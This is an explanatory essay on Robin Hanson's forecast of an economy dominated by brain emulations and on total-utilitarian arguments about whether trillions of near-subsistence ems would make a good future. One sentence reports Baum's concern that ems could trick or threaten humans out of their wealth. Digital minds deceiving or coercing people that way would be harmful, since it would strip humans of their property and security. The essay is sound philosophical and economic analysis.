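# Defenses of an emulation-dominated world as a good human future

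## What an emulation-dominated world would look like

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail, record its cells and the connections between them, and build a computer model that responds to signals as the original brain does. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls such a model an "em". He forecasts that once ems became cheap, they would take over nearly all paid work, multiply into the billions or trillions, and work long hours for pay that barely covers the cost of running them. Hanson thinks that most ems would be glad to exist and that such a world would be better than one in which they never arrive, though a number of his readers recoiled from the world he describes.

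Part of the disagreement is about how to add up lives. Total utilitarianism holds that the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. A life worth living contains more good than bad for the one who lives it, so its welfare is above zero. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an early essay on the same scenario, explains the phrase as "better to have existed than not". The rest of the disagreement is about why people recoil from the em world. Those who reject it have had to answer the suggestion that they suffer from status quo bias, which is a preference for the present state of things only because it is the present state.

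### What an em is

An em is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, and it behaves much as that person would. It has the person's memories, skills and temperament. With artificial eyes, ears and hands, it can hold a conversation or do a job.

Engineers could build an em without understanding how a brain produces thought. In his 1994 essay, Hanson compared the task to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, as long as they know the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. Ems would also stay human because engineers would not understand the mind's larger design well enough to change it. They could make only mind tweaks, small changes comparable to the effect of a drug. Hanson mostly leaves aside whether ems are conscious, and writes throughout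 as if they think and feel the way people do.

Emulation needs computers and brain scanners that are fast and cheap, as well as good models of each type of brain cell. Hanson guesses that all three will be ready within about a century, and assumes they will arrive before any other kind of AI can replace human workers wholesale.

An em is a computer file and a running process. It has no biological body, so it never has to eat and cannot catch a disease, and it can spend its whole life in virtual reality. Its speed depends on how much hardware its owner or employer rents for it. Anyone with spare hardware and access to the file can copy it. The copy wakes with the same memories and skills as the original, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ.

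Hanson works out the consequences with textbook economics, physics and sociology. To keep the baseline simple, he assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and where he has no firm figure he uses the most likely value or the one easiest to analyse. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex, he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without that condition. These figures estimate how often the analysis would help someone understand what is going on, not how likely the em world is to arrive as he describes it.

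### Why wages fall to subsistence

Suppose that hardware, energy, cooling and space for one em cost 100 a year, and that an em lawyer earns 1,000. Whoever pays for a second copy of the lawyer makes a profit of 900. The copy already knows the law and can start work the same day, so somebody will make it. As more lawyers compete for the same clients, the wage falls, say to 950, but the next copy still makes a profit of 850. Copying remains profitable, and so continues, until the wage falls close to the 100 it costs to run a worker.

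How many copies it takes to lower a wage depends on demand. If the wage for lawyers halves every time their number quadruples, lowering it from 1,000 to 100 takes a hundred times as many lawyers. Law schools would need decades to train that many people, but ems could be copied as soon as factories had built the computers to run them.

Lawyers' wages could fall even if most lawyers refused to send copies of themselves into a worse-paid life. In 1994, Hanson considered a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her kind. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living at the going wage. If wages are high enough, she agrees even when the copy must start in debt for its own brain and body. She keeps agreeing until the wage falls to her minimum, and colleagues who hold out for more lose their clients to her copies. Only a few ems need to reason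 this way, as long as there are too many of them to form a cartel. Pay ends up near the lowest wage that any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of the em who accepts it.

Hanson argues that selection would push wages down even if some ems would refuse to work for less than a comfortable wage. Ems who accept less make more copies, and lenders seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, the population comes to consist of capable people who value life even when it is hard, and wages fall towards subsistence.

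In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson put the result as a sum, which in symbols is

wage = H + T/N + m

H is the cost of renting and running the hardware. T is the cost of training one em for the job, and N is the number of trained copies that share that cost. The last term, m, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of work. If training costs a million and a million copies share it, training adds 1 to a wage of about 100. The margin m shrinks as more people compete. Hanson estimates that by the time laboratories have scanned 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful mind tweaks, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or no more than about 400 in the example.

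A subsistence wage just covers what it costs to keep a worker going, which for an em means hardware, energy, cooling and space. Economists call an economy with such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to this level when population can grow faster than output. An em economy would be unusual in that skilled and unskilled workers would earn about the same, according to a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan, one of its critics, reproduces on Econlib. Today a talented lawyer earns more than a janitor because talent is scarce. Once anybody can copy the best lawyer, talent is no longer scarce and the premium mostly disappears. Employers then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since the two cost about the same.

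Hanson thinks governments would need strong worldwide coordination, backed by strict surveillance, to stop the fall in wages. A country that set a high minimum wage would lose business to other countries, and its employers would be tempted to run hidden copies. He also thinks em slavery is possible but not very profitable, since an owner would save little by not paying workers who earn only enough to live on.

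### Growth, numbers and speed

Today an economy can build machines faster than it can raise and train people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that ems remove this limit. Factories would make workers as fast as they make machines, so labour and capital could grow together as long as land and raw materials lasted. He concludes that output, which now doubles in about fifteen years, might double in a month, a week or even less.

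For the book, Hanson settles on an economic doubling time of one month, based on two rough estimates. The first is that machine shops and factories today need about one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to those they contain. The second extrapolates from past changes in growth. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, says the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years under industry, so each change of era made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The article gives a range of a week to a month, which is somewhat faster than these factors imply, but one month fits both ranges.

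Caplan finds both estimates flimsy. He argues on Econlib (2016) that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would limit how fast any real factory could duplicate itself. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

If the economy doubles every month, it grows by a factor of about 4,000 in one year and nearly 17 million (2^24) in two. These totals depend heavily on the doubling time, and Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives a two-year factor of anywhere from thousands to perhaps billions.

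Most of this growth consists of more ems. Hanson expects "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" of them. In the book's chapter *Variations*, he adds that subsistence wages keep falling during the era as computing gets cheaper, so the em population, weighted by speed, grows faster than the economy.

Hanson expects the em era to last only one or two calendar years before something stranger replaces it. His estimate comes from earlier eras, in each of which the economy doubled between seven and ten times before a new way of life took over. At one doubling a month, the em economy would reach that point within a year.

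Those two years would feel much longer to most ems. Ems can run from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, so employers can choose a speed to suit the job. Hanson puts the typical speed near a thousand times human, at which an em experiences about 2.7 years in a calendar day and 2,000 years in a two-year era. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he linked that speed to the length of a career: an em lives through roughly a century while the economy doubles once, and after about that long its mind has become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Growth that looks explosive to a biological human would therefore look slow to an em.

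Ems that run faster also need to live closer together. They can meet in virtual reality without moving, but only if signals pass between them faster than they can react. An em running at a thousand times human speed has to stay within about 15 kilometres of the ems it meets, because light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which the em experiences as a tenth of a second. So ems crowd into a few very dense, very hot cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

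### Clans, spurs and retirement

Because employers can have as many copies of the best worker as they want, they have little use for the second best. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from about a thousand humans, as exceptional as Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state. All the ems descended from one scanned human form a clan. If there were a trillion ems in a thousand clans, the average clan would have a billion members, who would share a name, childhood memories and a reputation. Ems would trust their clan more than people now trust their families. In Hanson's scenario, clans raise money for their members, negotiate with employers, take legal responsibility for what members do, and use the records of millions of near-identical lives to coach each em.

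Employers would typically copy whole teams at once, and the members of a team would work, socialise and retire together. Hanson suggests they would work about 12 of every 24 subjective hours, mostly at a desk in a virtual office. Virtual surroundings would cost very little compared with running the em's own brain, so even the poorest em could have a beautiful office and a splendid home, with no hunger, dirt or illness. A minority would do physical work in robot bodies. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, a body that felt natural would be only a millimetre or two tall.

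A spur is an em copy made for a task of a few hours, after which it ends or retires to a much slower speed. Employers would use spurs to save money. An ordinary em who works 8 hours and rests for 16 needs hardware for all 24. A copy that starts the day rested, works 8 hours and stops needs hardware for only 8, so each hour of work costs a third as much. The employer loses whatever the spur learned on the job, and that loss can outweigh the saving in work where experience accumulates. For a great many tasks it does not, and Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy. He also thinks ems would regard the end of a spur much as people regard an evening they cannot remember. Ems who saw it as death would seldom agree to make spurs, so employers would choose other ems instead.

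After one or more subjective centuries, longer-lived ems grow too rigid to earn a living. They can then end, or retire by slowing down. Alexander calculates on Slate Star Codex that if a year at human speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents, which $10 in savings at 1% interest would cover indefinitely. The drawback is that a two-year em era would pass in less than 18 subjective hours at that speed, and a war or a collapse at any point in it would kill the retiree.

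### Where biological humans stand

In this forecast, biological humans lose nearly all their jobs, because an em does the same work for far less than it costs to feed a human. But humans start out owning the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the em economy grows, and Hanson expects most of them to live off these assets, well away from the em cities. If $10,000 in shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $41 million after a year. Human holdings as a whole would grow more slowly than the economy, so the human share of the world's wealth would shrink even as human wealth rose fast.

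People who own nothing have no such protection. Hanson told io9 that they may or may not receive charity from other humans, and that charity from ems might be an offer to become an em.

All of this assumes that ems leave human property alone. Hanson thinks they might, since societies today seldom rob or kill their retirees. He attributes this partly to the threat that doing so would pose to laws and financial institutions that everyone else relies on, and partly to the ties between young and old. If ems use the same courts, banks and markets as humans, the same considerations should restrain them. He therefore favours integrating the two populations and warns against keeping ems apart. In a reply to Caplan on Econlib (2016), he called a comfortable retirement for humans "a reasonable hope" but said he could offer few guarantees. He added that even if humans came through the year or two of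 the em era unharmed, he could say little about what might happen to them afterwards.

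## The total-utilitarian argument for trillions of ems

### What Hanson says about the value of the em world

Late in *The Age of Em*, in the chapter *Choices*, Hanson asks whether such a world would be good, whether people should encourage or discourage it, and what small changes might improve it. He says the answer depends on the criteria. People who care little about anything beyond the near future will give the em era a value of zero however it turns out, while those who care mainly about the very distant future will value it for its effect on later ages, a subject he leaves outside the book.

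Hanson then looks at the criteria most people seem to use. He describes a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues had people evaluate possible futures for 2050. The respondents cared mostly about benevolence, meaning how honest, warm, caring and friendly future people would be. They gave a little weight to self-discipline, equality, meaning in life and the environment, and hardly any to population, pleasure, wealth, freedom or disease. Hanson suspects that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking partly serves to make a good impression on others. In his view, people show respect for today's norms by asking whether future people will follow them. A total utilitarian would almost reverse the respondents' priorities, giving great weight to population and pleasure and valuing warmth and honesty only as far as they made lives better.

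In an online discussion, a participant pressed Hanson to compare the em world with life now. Hanson objected that nobody faces that choice, but he agreed to compare a humanity that continues without ems with one in which they arrive as he forecasts. The second, he said, adds trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway "with a similar quality of life". He concluded: "That sounds good to me." One critic in the discussion wanted better lives rather than more of them.

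That judgement adds up lives as a total utilitarian would, but Hanson does not present himself as one. On Econlib (2016), he calls himself an "expert on facts, not on values". As an economist he uses a different standard, efficiency, which measures how far people get what they want. In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes efficiency analysis as a tool for finding deals that leave everyone better off. He says it should count anyone who can have wants and take part in deals, including robots, animals and future people who may never exist. Adam Ozimek had objected that if the preferences of the non-existent count, society's first priority would be to bring as many of them as possible into existence, most easily by mandating pregnancy. Hanson replied that efficiency is the wrong tool for choosing moral acts.

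Hanson calls the wider approach "dealism". In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, on Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes it from preference utilitarianism, which holds that it is morally right to give everyone more of what they want. Dealism involves no such moral claim. A dealist gives policy advice to help people find outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less.

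The contract lawyer who agrees to be copied shows how economic efficiency differs from total utilitarianism. Her copy gets a life it values and pays for its hardware, and the employer makes a profit. An economist can call that a good deal without adding up anyone's happiness, although colleagues whose wages fall would need compensation before everyone gained. Efficiency analysis also usually measures wants by what people would pay, so a rich human's wishes count for more than those of an em on subsistence wages, whereas a total utilitarian gives equal amounts of welfare equal weight, whoever has them.

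Caplan (2012) doubts that dealism is as free of morality as Hanson claims. He suspects that Hanson holds it because Hanson thinks it is right to keep agreements and wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal. Total utilitarianism is the simplest theory on which adding trillions of modestly good lives is a large improvement, so it is the clearest test of Hanson's judgement, whatever his deeper commitments.

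### Forecasting or advocacy

Caplan also accuses Hanson of alternating between describing the em world and promoting it. In the book, Hanson tells readers who find subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals, almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and a billion people today have lived at subsistence level. Caplan replies on Econlib that no middle-class parent would be reassured to hear this about their child's future. Hanson answers that he was reminding readers of an important consideration, and that it was not his job to make them like the em era. Caplan calls this a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when criticized, and later returns to the bold one.

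Baum (2017) makes a similar complaint in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal Futures. Baum calls Hanson's book "pro-em" and points to a passage that proposes subsidies to bring the em era sooner and to make the transition smoother and more equal. Baum thinks ems could trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, so humans would probably die out or scrape by. Baum therefore finds the position weakly supported and possibly dangerous. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had tried not to take much of a position on the em world's overall value. He described the book's section on evaluation as a neutral review of many approaches, and complained that readers always look for such a position and then find it poorly defended.

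Hanson's proposal to hasten the em era is hard to reconcile with neutrality, unless he means it only for readers who already want that era to come. But the charge that he isn't neutral concerns how he presents his work, and his forecast could be accurate even if the world it describes would be terrible. His statement that adding trillions of ems sounds good is an explicit value judgement, so it needs a separate argument.

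### Adding up the lives

Suppose every life has a welfare score, with zero for a life that contains as much bad as good. For a population of humans and ems,

total welfare = (number of humans × their average welfare) + (number of ems × their average welfare)

Ten billion humans with a welfare of 8 each have a total welfare of 80 billion. If a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each join them, the total rises to 1,080 billion, while the average falls from 8 to about 1.07. A total utilitarian does not object to the lower average. No human is worse off, and each em has a life worth living.

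If the ems' welfare is −0.1 instead, they subtract 100 billion and the total drops to −20 billion. The huge number of ems gives the argument its strength, but it also makes the total very sensitive to their average welfare. With a trillion ems, a change of only 0.08 in that average shifts the total by as much as the entire welfare of humanity. Hanson's evidence that ems would be content therefore has to be good enough to establish whether their average welfare is above or below zero.

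A trillion ems could make the world worse even if most of them were glad to exist. Suppose 90% have a welfare of 1 and the other 10% have −10. The happy majority adds 900 billion and the unhappy minority subtracts 1,000 billion, for a total of −100 billion. The result also depends on how heavily suffering counts. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that, allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods. If the unhappy tenth instead have a welfare of −2, the unweighted total is 900 − 200 = 700 billion, but counting their negative welfare five times over makes it 900 − 1,000 = −100 billion.

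Hanson's comparison also assumes that the humans "would exist anyway". If ems replaced them, total welfare would be 1,000 billion, which is 80 billion less than if both existed but more than the 80 billion of a world with only humans. Ems would need an average welfare of only 0.08 to make up for the loss of every human. Anyone who uses total utilitarianism to defend adding ems must therefore also accept that, on these figures, replacing humans with ems would be better than having no ems. Hanson ranked the three outcomes in the same order when Caplan asked him to score them from 0 to 10.

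However, the sum gives little reason to sacrifice humans when both groups can live well. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that turn resources into welfare very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. After two years of growth at the rate Hanson assumes, a ten-thousandth of the economy would be about 1,700 times today's world output. Shulman and Bostrom think the main difficulty is making such a bargain last once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. They also acknowledge that a simple utilitarian would hand over the last 0.01% to the digital minds as soon as humans stopped being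 useful.

### Ems as well off as humans, and ems barely above zero

A welfare of 1 is much lower than Hanson's wording implies. If ems have a quality of life similar to that of humans, they also score 8, and the argument no longer depends on total utilitarianism. The table compares the cases, with totals in billions. Its last column follows a critical-level view, which values each life at its welfare minus some positive level, here 2, so a life below that level counts as a loss.

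| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum above a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 8 | 80 | 8 | 60 |
| The same humans and a trillion ems at 8 | 8,080 | 8 | 6,060 |
| The same humans and a trillion ems at 1 | 1,080 | 1.07 | −940 |
| The same humans and a trillion ems at −0.1 | −20 | −0.02 | −2,040 |
| A trillion ems at 1 and no humans | 1,000 | 1 | −1,000 |

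Adding ems who live as well as humans raises total welfare and the critical-level sum and leaves average welfare unchanged. It is also an improvement under what MacAskill calls variable-value views, which combine total and average welfare. Most of the dispute is therefore about ems who are much worse off than humans but still have welfare above zero. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued against Hanson that if a life worth living has to be well above subsistence, not just barely above it, the em world contains "a trillion lives not worth living".

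Critical-level views have an awkward consequence of their own, since they can imply that it is better to create miserable ems than mildly happy ones. If the critical level is 2, a trillion mildly happy ems at welfare level 1 count as a loss of 1,000 billion, while a hundred billion miserable ems at −5 count as a loss of only 700 billion.

If the ems' lives are barely worth living, the argument becomes a case of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ranking a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 above ten billion humans with a welfare of 8 is a mild case. If each em had a welfare of only 0.001, total utilitarianism would still favor the ems once there were more than 80 trillion of them.

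The conclusion is hard to reject because a short series of plausible steps leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out these steps. Suppose world A has ten billion people at welfare level 8. World A+ has the same people at the same level, plus ten billion others at 4 whose existence harms nobody. It is hard to see why A+ would be worse than A. World B has twenty billion people, all at 7. B is better than A+ because its average welfare is higher (7 rather than 6) and it is more equal. So B is better than A, if all these worlds are comparable. Repeating the steps produces ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, until every life is barely worth living.

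Hanson's comparison needs only the move from A to A+, because it adds ems to a human population that carries on as before, and nobody has to give up an excellent life. A critic who rejects this move must hold that adding people with lives worth living can make the world worse, or at least no better, even when it harms nobody. The full Repugnant Conclusion applies when people must choose between the em world and a smaller population with much better lives.

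One can resist this argument by holding a person-affecting view, on which morality is about helping people who exist, and creating happy people is not in itself good. On that view, creating trillions of ems adds no value, and the em world is worse if it harms the humans already alive. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give people today no moral reason to limit the effects of climate change on future generations. They also describe asymmetric versions, on which creating happy lives is not good but creating miserable ones is bad. For someone with such a view, a small risk of miserable ems can outweigh a large chance of contented ones. None of these views justifies neglecting ems once they exist, because they are then among the existing people whom morality is about helping.

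Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the case against it rests on a bare intuition, which several things may distort, and that theories designed to avoid the conclusion have consequences that are even harder to believe. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, list some possible distortions. People have a poor grasp of very large numbers and of how small amounts add up. They may picture themselves among the well-off population. They may also hear "barely worth living" and imagine a bad life. The last mistake is easy to make about ems because "subsistence" suggests hunger and dirt, which Hanson's ems would not experience.

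In a 2021 joint statement in the journal Utilitas, Zuber and 28 co-authors agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other features of a theory matter and may prove decisive. As a group, they neither endorse nor reject the conclusion or total utilitarianism. Their reasons differ. Some think the conclusion is true, while others think the idea of a life worth living may be too unclear for anyone to evaluate the conclusion. They also quote Parfit, who late in his career called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

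Average utilitarianism can also favor a larger, less happy population, as Zuber and colleagues note, once it counts people whom the choice cannot affect, such as those who lived in the past. Suppose a trillion past people had an average welfare of 0.5. Adding ten billion people at 8 would raise the average over all time to about 0.57. Adding a trillion people at 1 would raise it to 0.75, so someone who cares only about that average would choose the larger and much less happy group.

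They also suggest that the conclusion may never matter in practice, because the enormous population it requires may be impossible. This reply works less well for ems, because Hanson's forecast describes one way such a population could come about.

Spears (2021), one of the signatories, summarised the statement on an online forum, where some readers objected that it offered little argument and relied mainly on its signatories' reputations. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position on what a theory must do. The objection has some force, since signatures do not make a conclusion less repugnant. But the statement also collects reasons that its signatories and others had argued for elsewhere, and critics of the em world need to answer these if they rest their case on the Repugnant Conclusion. Defenders still have to argue for total utilitarianism, which the statement leaves open.

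### Counting fast minds, spurs and copies

The sums so far count each em as one life of ordinary length. But ems would run at different speeds, and many would last only hours. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the welfare a fast digital mind gains from a longer life should be measured by the time it experiences, not clock time. The natural unit is then the subjective person-year, one year as one person experiences it.

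A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed for 1.5 calendar years would live through

10^12 × 1,000 × 1.5 = 1.5 × 10^15 subjective person-years

If ems live a total of 1.5 quadrillion years, ten billion humans would need 150,000 years to live as many. If a human year has a welfare of 8 and an em year a welfare of 1, the ems' total welfare equals that of ten billion humans over 18,750 years. A short em era can therefore outweigh thousands of years of human civilisation, but not necessarily a civilisation that would otherwise last more than 18,750 years.

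The figure assumes a trillion ems for the whole period. If the population instead doubled every month and reached a trillion only at the end, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^14 subjective person-years, less than a tenth as much. Ten billion humans would live that many person-years in 12,000 years.

Counting subjective time also keeps the sum from depending on how employers arrange the work. The hardware that runs one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run about a thousand ems at human speed. Either way, the ems would live about a thousand subjective years per calendar year, but a headcount would show about a thousand times as many people in the slower arrangement.

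Spurs make the choice of unit more important. If every subjective hour is equally good, a total utilitarian counts 1,095 spurs, each an em copied for an eight-hour task, as one year of life. But spurs don't get the leisure that ordinary ems do. If an ordinary em splits its day equally between work at a welfare rate of 0.2 and leisure at a rate of 1.8, its day averages 1. A spur that works and then ends averages only 0.2. If spurs do most of the work, an estimate based on the full day of a longer-lived em will be too high.

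On a critical-level view, it also matters where one life ends and another begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that on such a view, a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings could even have negative value. Suppose welfare accumulates at 1 per subjective year and each life has to reach 2 before it adds anything. A single em who lives for a hundred years contributes 100 − 2 = 98. The same hundred years split among 109,500 separate eight-hour spurs contribute 100 − 219,000 = −218,900. The deduction can be understood as a penalty for each death. If ems are right to see the end of a spur as no worse than a forgotten evening, the spur is an episode in a longer life, and its end is not a separate death to penalize.

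Another difficulty is how to count near-identical copies. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same person. The answer makes no difference to a total utilitarian who adds up experiences, because a billion clan members who each have a good day have a billion good days in total either way. It would matter to someone who thinks a repeated experience adds little or nothing. At the extreme, if each of a thousand clans counted as one person with one life's welfare, a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each would add only 1,000 to humanity's 80 billion. That view is hard to defend for ems who live and work apart, since their experiences differ. A milder discount for lack of variety is easier to defend, and it would reduce the em total without eliminating it.

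### Better uses of the same resources

Even if Hanson is right on every point so far, it follows only that the em world is better than a world without ems. A total utilitarian wants the most total welfare possible, so they have to compare the em world with whatever else people could do with the same energy, land and computers.

One alternative is fewer ems with better lives. Suppose it costs 100 a year to run an em with a welfare of 1, and 150 to run one with a welfare of 2, including the output lost to shorter hours. The resources needed for a trillion ems at the lower standard would support about 667 billion at the higher one, and total welfare would rise from 1,000 billion to about 1,333 billion. In general, with fixed resources, a higher standard of living increases total welfare whenever it raises welfare per em by a larger proportion than cost per em.

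This condition is easy to meet for ems barely above zero, because even a small improvement can double their welfare. It is much harder to meet for ems at 8. If the same extra spending raised their welfare from 8 to 9, the total would fall from 8,000 billion to 6,000 billion. Hanson's crowded, competitive economy may thus be close to the best arrangement if ems already live well. If their lives are barely tolerable, a total utilitarian would want fewer ems in better conditions, which competition would not bring about on its own because it pushes wages down to subsistence. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* argues more generally that someone can accept the Repugnant Conclusion without thinking that a world of lives barely worth living is the best one to build with a fixed stock of resources.

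Another alternative is to build minds that are not copies of human brains. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Ems would have some of these advantages, since they are easy to copy, cheap to run and able to think fast. But they would keep human psychology, which evolved to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Boredom and tolerance weaken pleasures over time. Pain may also be more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers who understood minds well enough could in principle build some without these limits. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the human brain had exactly the best size and structure for producing welfare. Much of the cortex, for example, processes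 detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

Suppose engineered minds with a welfare of 10 cost no more to run than ems with a welfare of 1. A trillion engineered minds would have a total welfare of 10 trillion, and running ems instead would lose nine-tenths of that total. Hanson assumes that engineers in the em era could only tweak minds, so this option might not exist then, but it could matter for what people do before or after that era.

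In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many futures that look wonderful would achieve only a small fraction of the value of a best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with plenty of everything. A total utilitarian might think this falls far short, because a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to the solar system. This helps Hanson against critics who would prefer a small and comfortable human future, and it also means that a world without ems is a low standard for judging the em world.

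The best use of resources also depends on what welfare is. If only pleasant experience matters, hardware that runs a hard-working em might do more good running a mind in constant bliss. If friendship, achievement and understanding also count, an em with a close team and demanding work could have a better life than the blissful mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a technologically advanced society that acted on the wrong theory of welfare could lose almost everything of value.

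Hanson has a practical answer to all these alternatives. In the discussion where he welcomed the addition of trillions of ems, he said that people overestimate their influence over such large matters. They might make an em world arrive a little sooner or more smoothly, but they cannot choose between ems, another kind of AI and neither. If he is right, a better use of resources that nobody can bring about is no reason to oppose ems. But nobody can choose a world without ems either, so his own comparison with that world is little help in deciding what to do. It would be more useful to ask which version of the em world to aim for, and the case for better-off ems still applies to that question.

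### Filling the universe with life

Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias post *In Praise of Low Needs* that the universe looks almost entirely dead, and he hopes humanity's descendants will fill it with life. He accepts that the quality of that life matters, but worries more that there may be none, because those descendants could kill themselves or stop growing.

He estimates that humans have increased their ability to achieve their ends by a factor of about ten million since they first appeared. Filling the universe would take between three and ten more increases of that size. Three would multiply present capacity by 10^21, enough to give one in a thousand of the observable universe's roughly 10^24 stars as many rich humans as Earth has now. Ten would multiply it by 10^70, enough to go from today's 10^10 humans to one humanlike creature for each of the universe's roughly 10^80 atoms.

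Hanson fears that wealth could stop this growth. Once people have food and safety, they turn to "higher" needs such as self-fulfilment, and many come to see further growth as a threat to nature, indigenous cultures or a humane working life. Nearly all growth so far occurred among creatures busy meeting basic needs, and he is not sure that contented rich societies would continue it. On this view, the long hours and near-subsistence living that trouble many readers could be an advantage, because they would make an em economy less likely to settle into comfortable stability.

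MacAskill argues that improving the future humanity will have if it survives deserves similar priority to ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its expected future if it does is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. MacAskill still gives the two aims only similar priority because he is less sure that anyone can improve the long-run future in this way. But on these figures, a total utilitarian could not treat the quality of future lives as secondary.

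Either way, the distant future far outweighs the em era. Hanson's lower figure, 10^21 times today's population, comes to about 10^31 people. If each lived for just one year, a one-in-a-trillion change in the chance of their existing would be worth 10^19 person-years, thousands of times more than the 1.5 × 10^15 that ems would live through during the era. A total utilitarian would therefore judge the em world mostly by whether it makes a large and good future more likely, a subject Hanson leaves out of his book.

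## Whether the typical em would be content

A trillion ems add to the world's welfare only if the average em's life is worth living. Hanson expects it to be, and the opening summary of his book ends, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." His reasons concern who the ems are, what surrounds them, whom they compare themselves with and what they remember.

### Why Hanson expects ems to be content

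Employers would copy people who are both good at their work and willing to do a great deal of it. Hanson expects the leading clans to consist of workaholics who love their jobs. Work would take up half or more of an em's waking hours, so an em who enjoys it would have a much better life than one who merely puts up with it. Most ems would also remember agreeing to their task before being copied, and Hanson thinks this would make them more grateful to exist than people are today.

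If an em became depressed or lovesick, its team could also go back to a version saved before the trouble began. That would cut short a good deal of misery, but a team would have a commercial reason to do it only when the unhappiness slowed the work.

Caplan accepts that employers would select their workers, and asks on Econlib why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Ems like that might well be content. But they would have less of the friendship, romance and ambition that Hanson describes, so anyone who thinks these things make a life good would rate the ems' lives lower than the ems themselves do.

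The easiest part of the case to accept is that an em's surroundings would be comfortable. A human near subsistence feels hunger and cold, but an em in virtual reality would feel neither unless somebody built those sensations in. An em that can barely pay for its hardware may therefore feel as comfortable as a rich one, until it can no longer pay. Hanson also says that poor ems need not fear sudden, unexpected death. That claim is less secure, since a recession that eliminated an em's job could also end its life.

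However, freedom from pain can only raise a bad life's welfare to zero, and anything above that has to come from something else. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant objected that people can get only so much pleasure from luxurious surroundings. Another thought competition would favour ems who ignored the luxury and focused entirely on their jobs. A participant addressed as "Robin", evidently Hanson, replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Even so, most of the good in a typical em's life would have to come from its work and the company of its team.

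Hanson argues that poverty hurts less when everyone is poor. In a rich country, a poor person is reminded daily of having less than others. Most ems would earn about the same as the ems around them, so low pay would not set anyone apart. But Hanson also expects ems to differ more than people do now in wealth and speed, with faster ems enjoying higher status and society splitting into distinct classes. A poor em might therefore mind being slow even if it felt no shame about its wage.

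The argument from memory is more troublesome. Hanson writes that even though most ems work hard most of the time, most remember a lot of recent leisure. This is possible because of spurs, the short-lived copies who he thinks will make up most ems at any one time. Suppose an em rests for 16 hours and then makes ten spurs, each of which works for 8 hours and ends. Every spur remembers a day that was two-thirds leisure. But the leisure happened only once, while the spurs worked 80 hours between them, so leisure made up only a sixth of the 96 hours lived.

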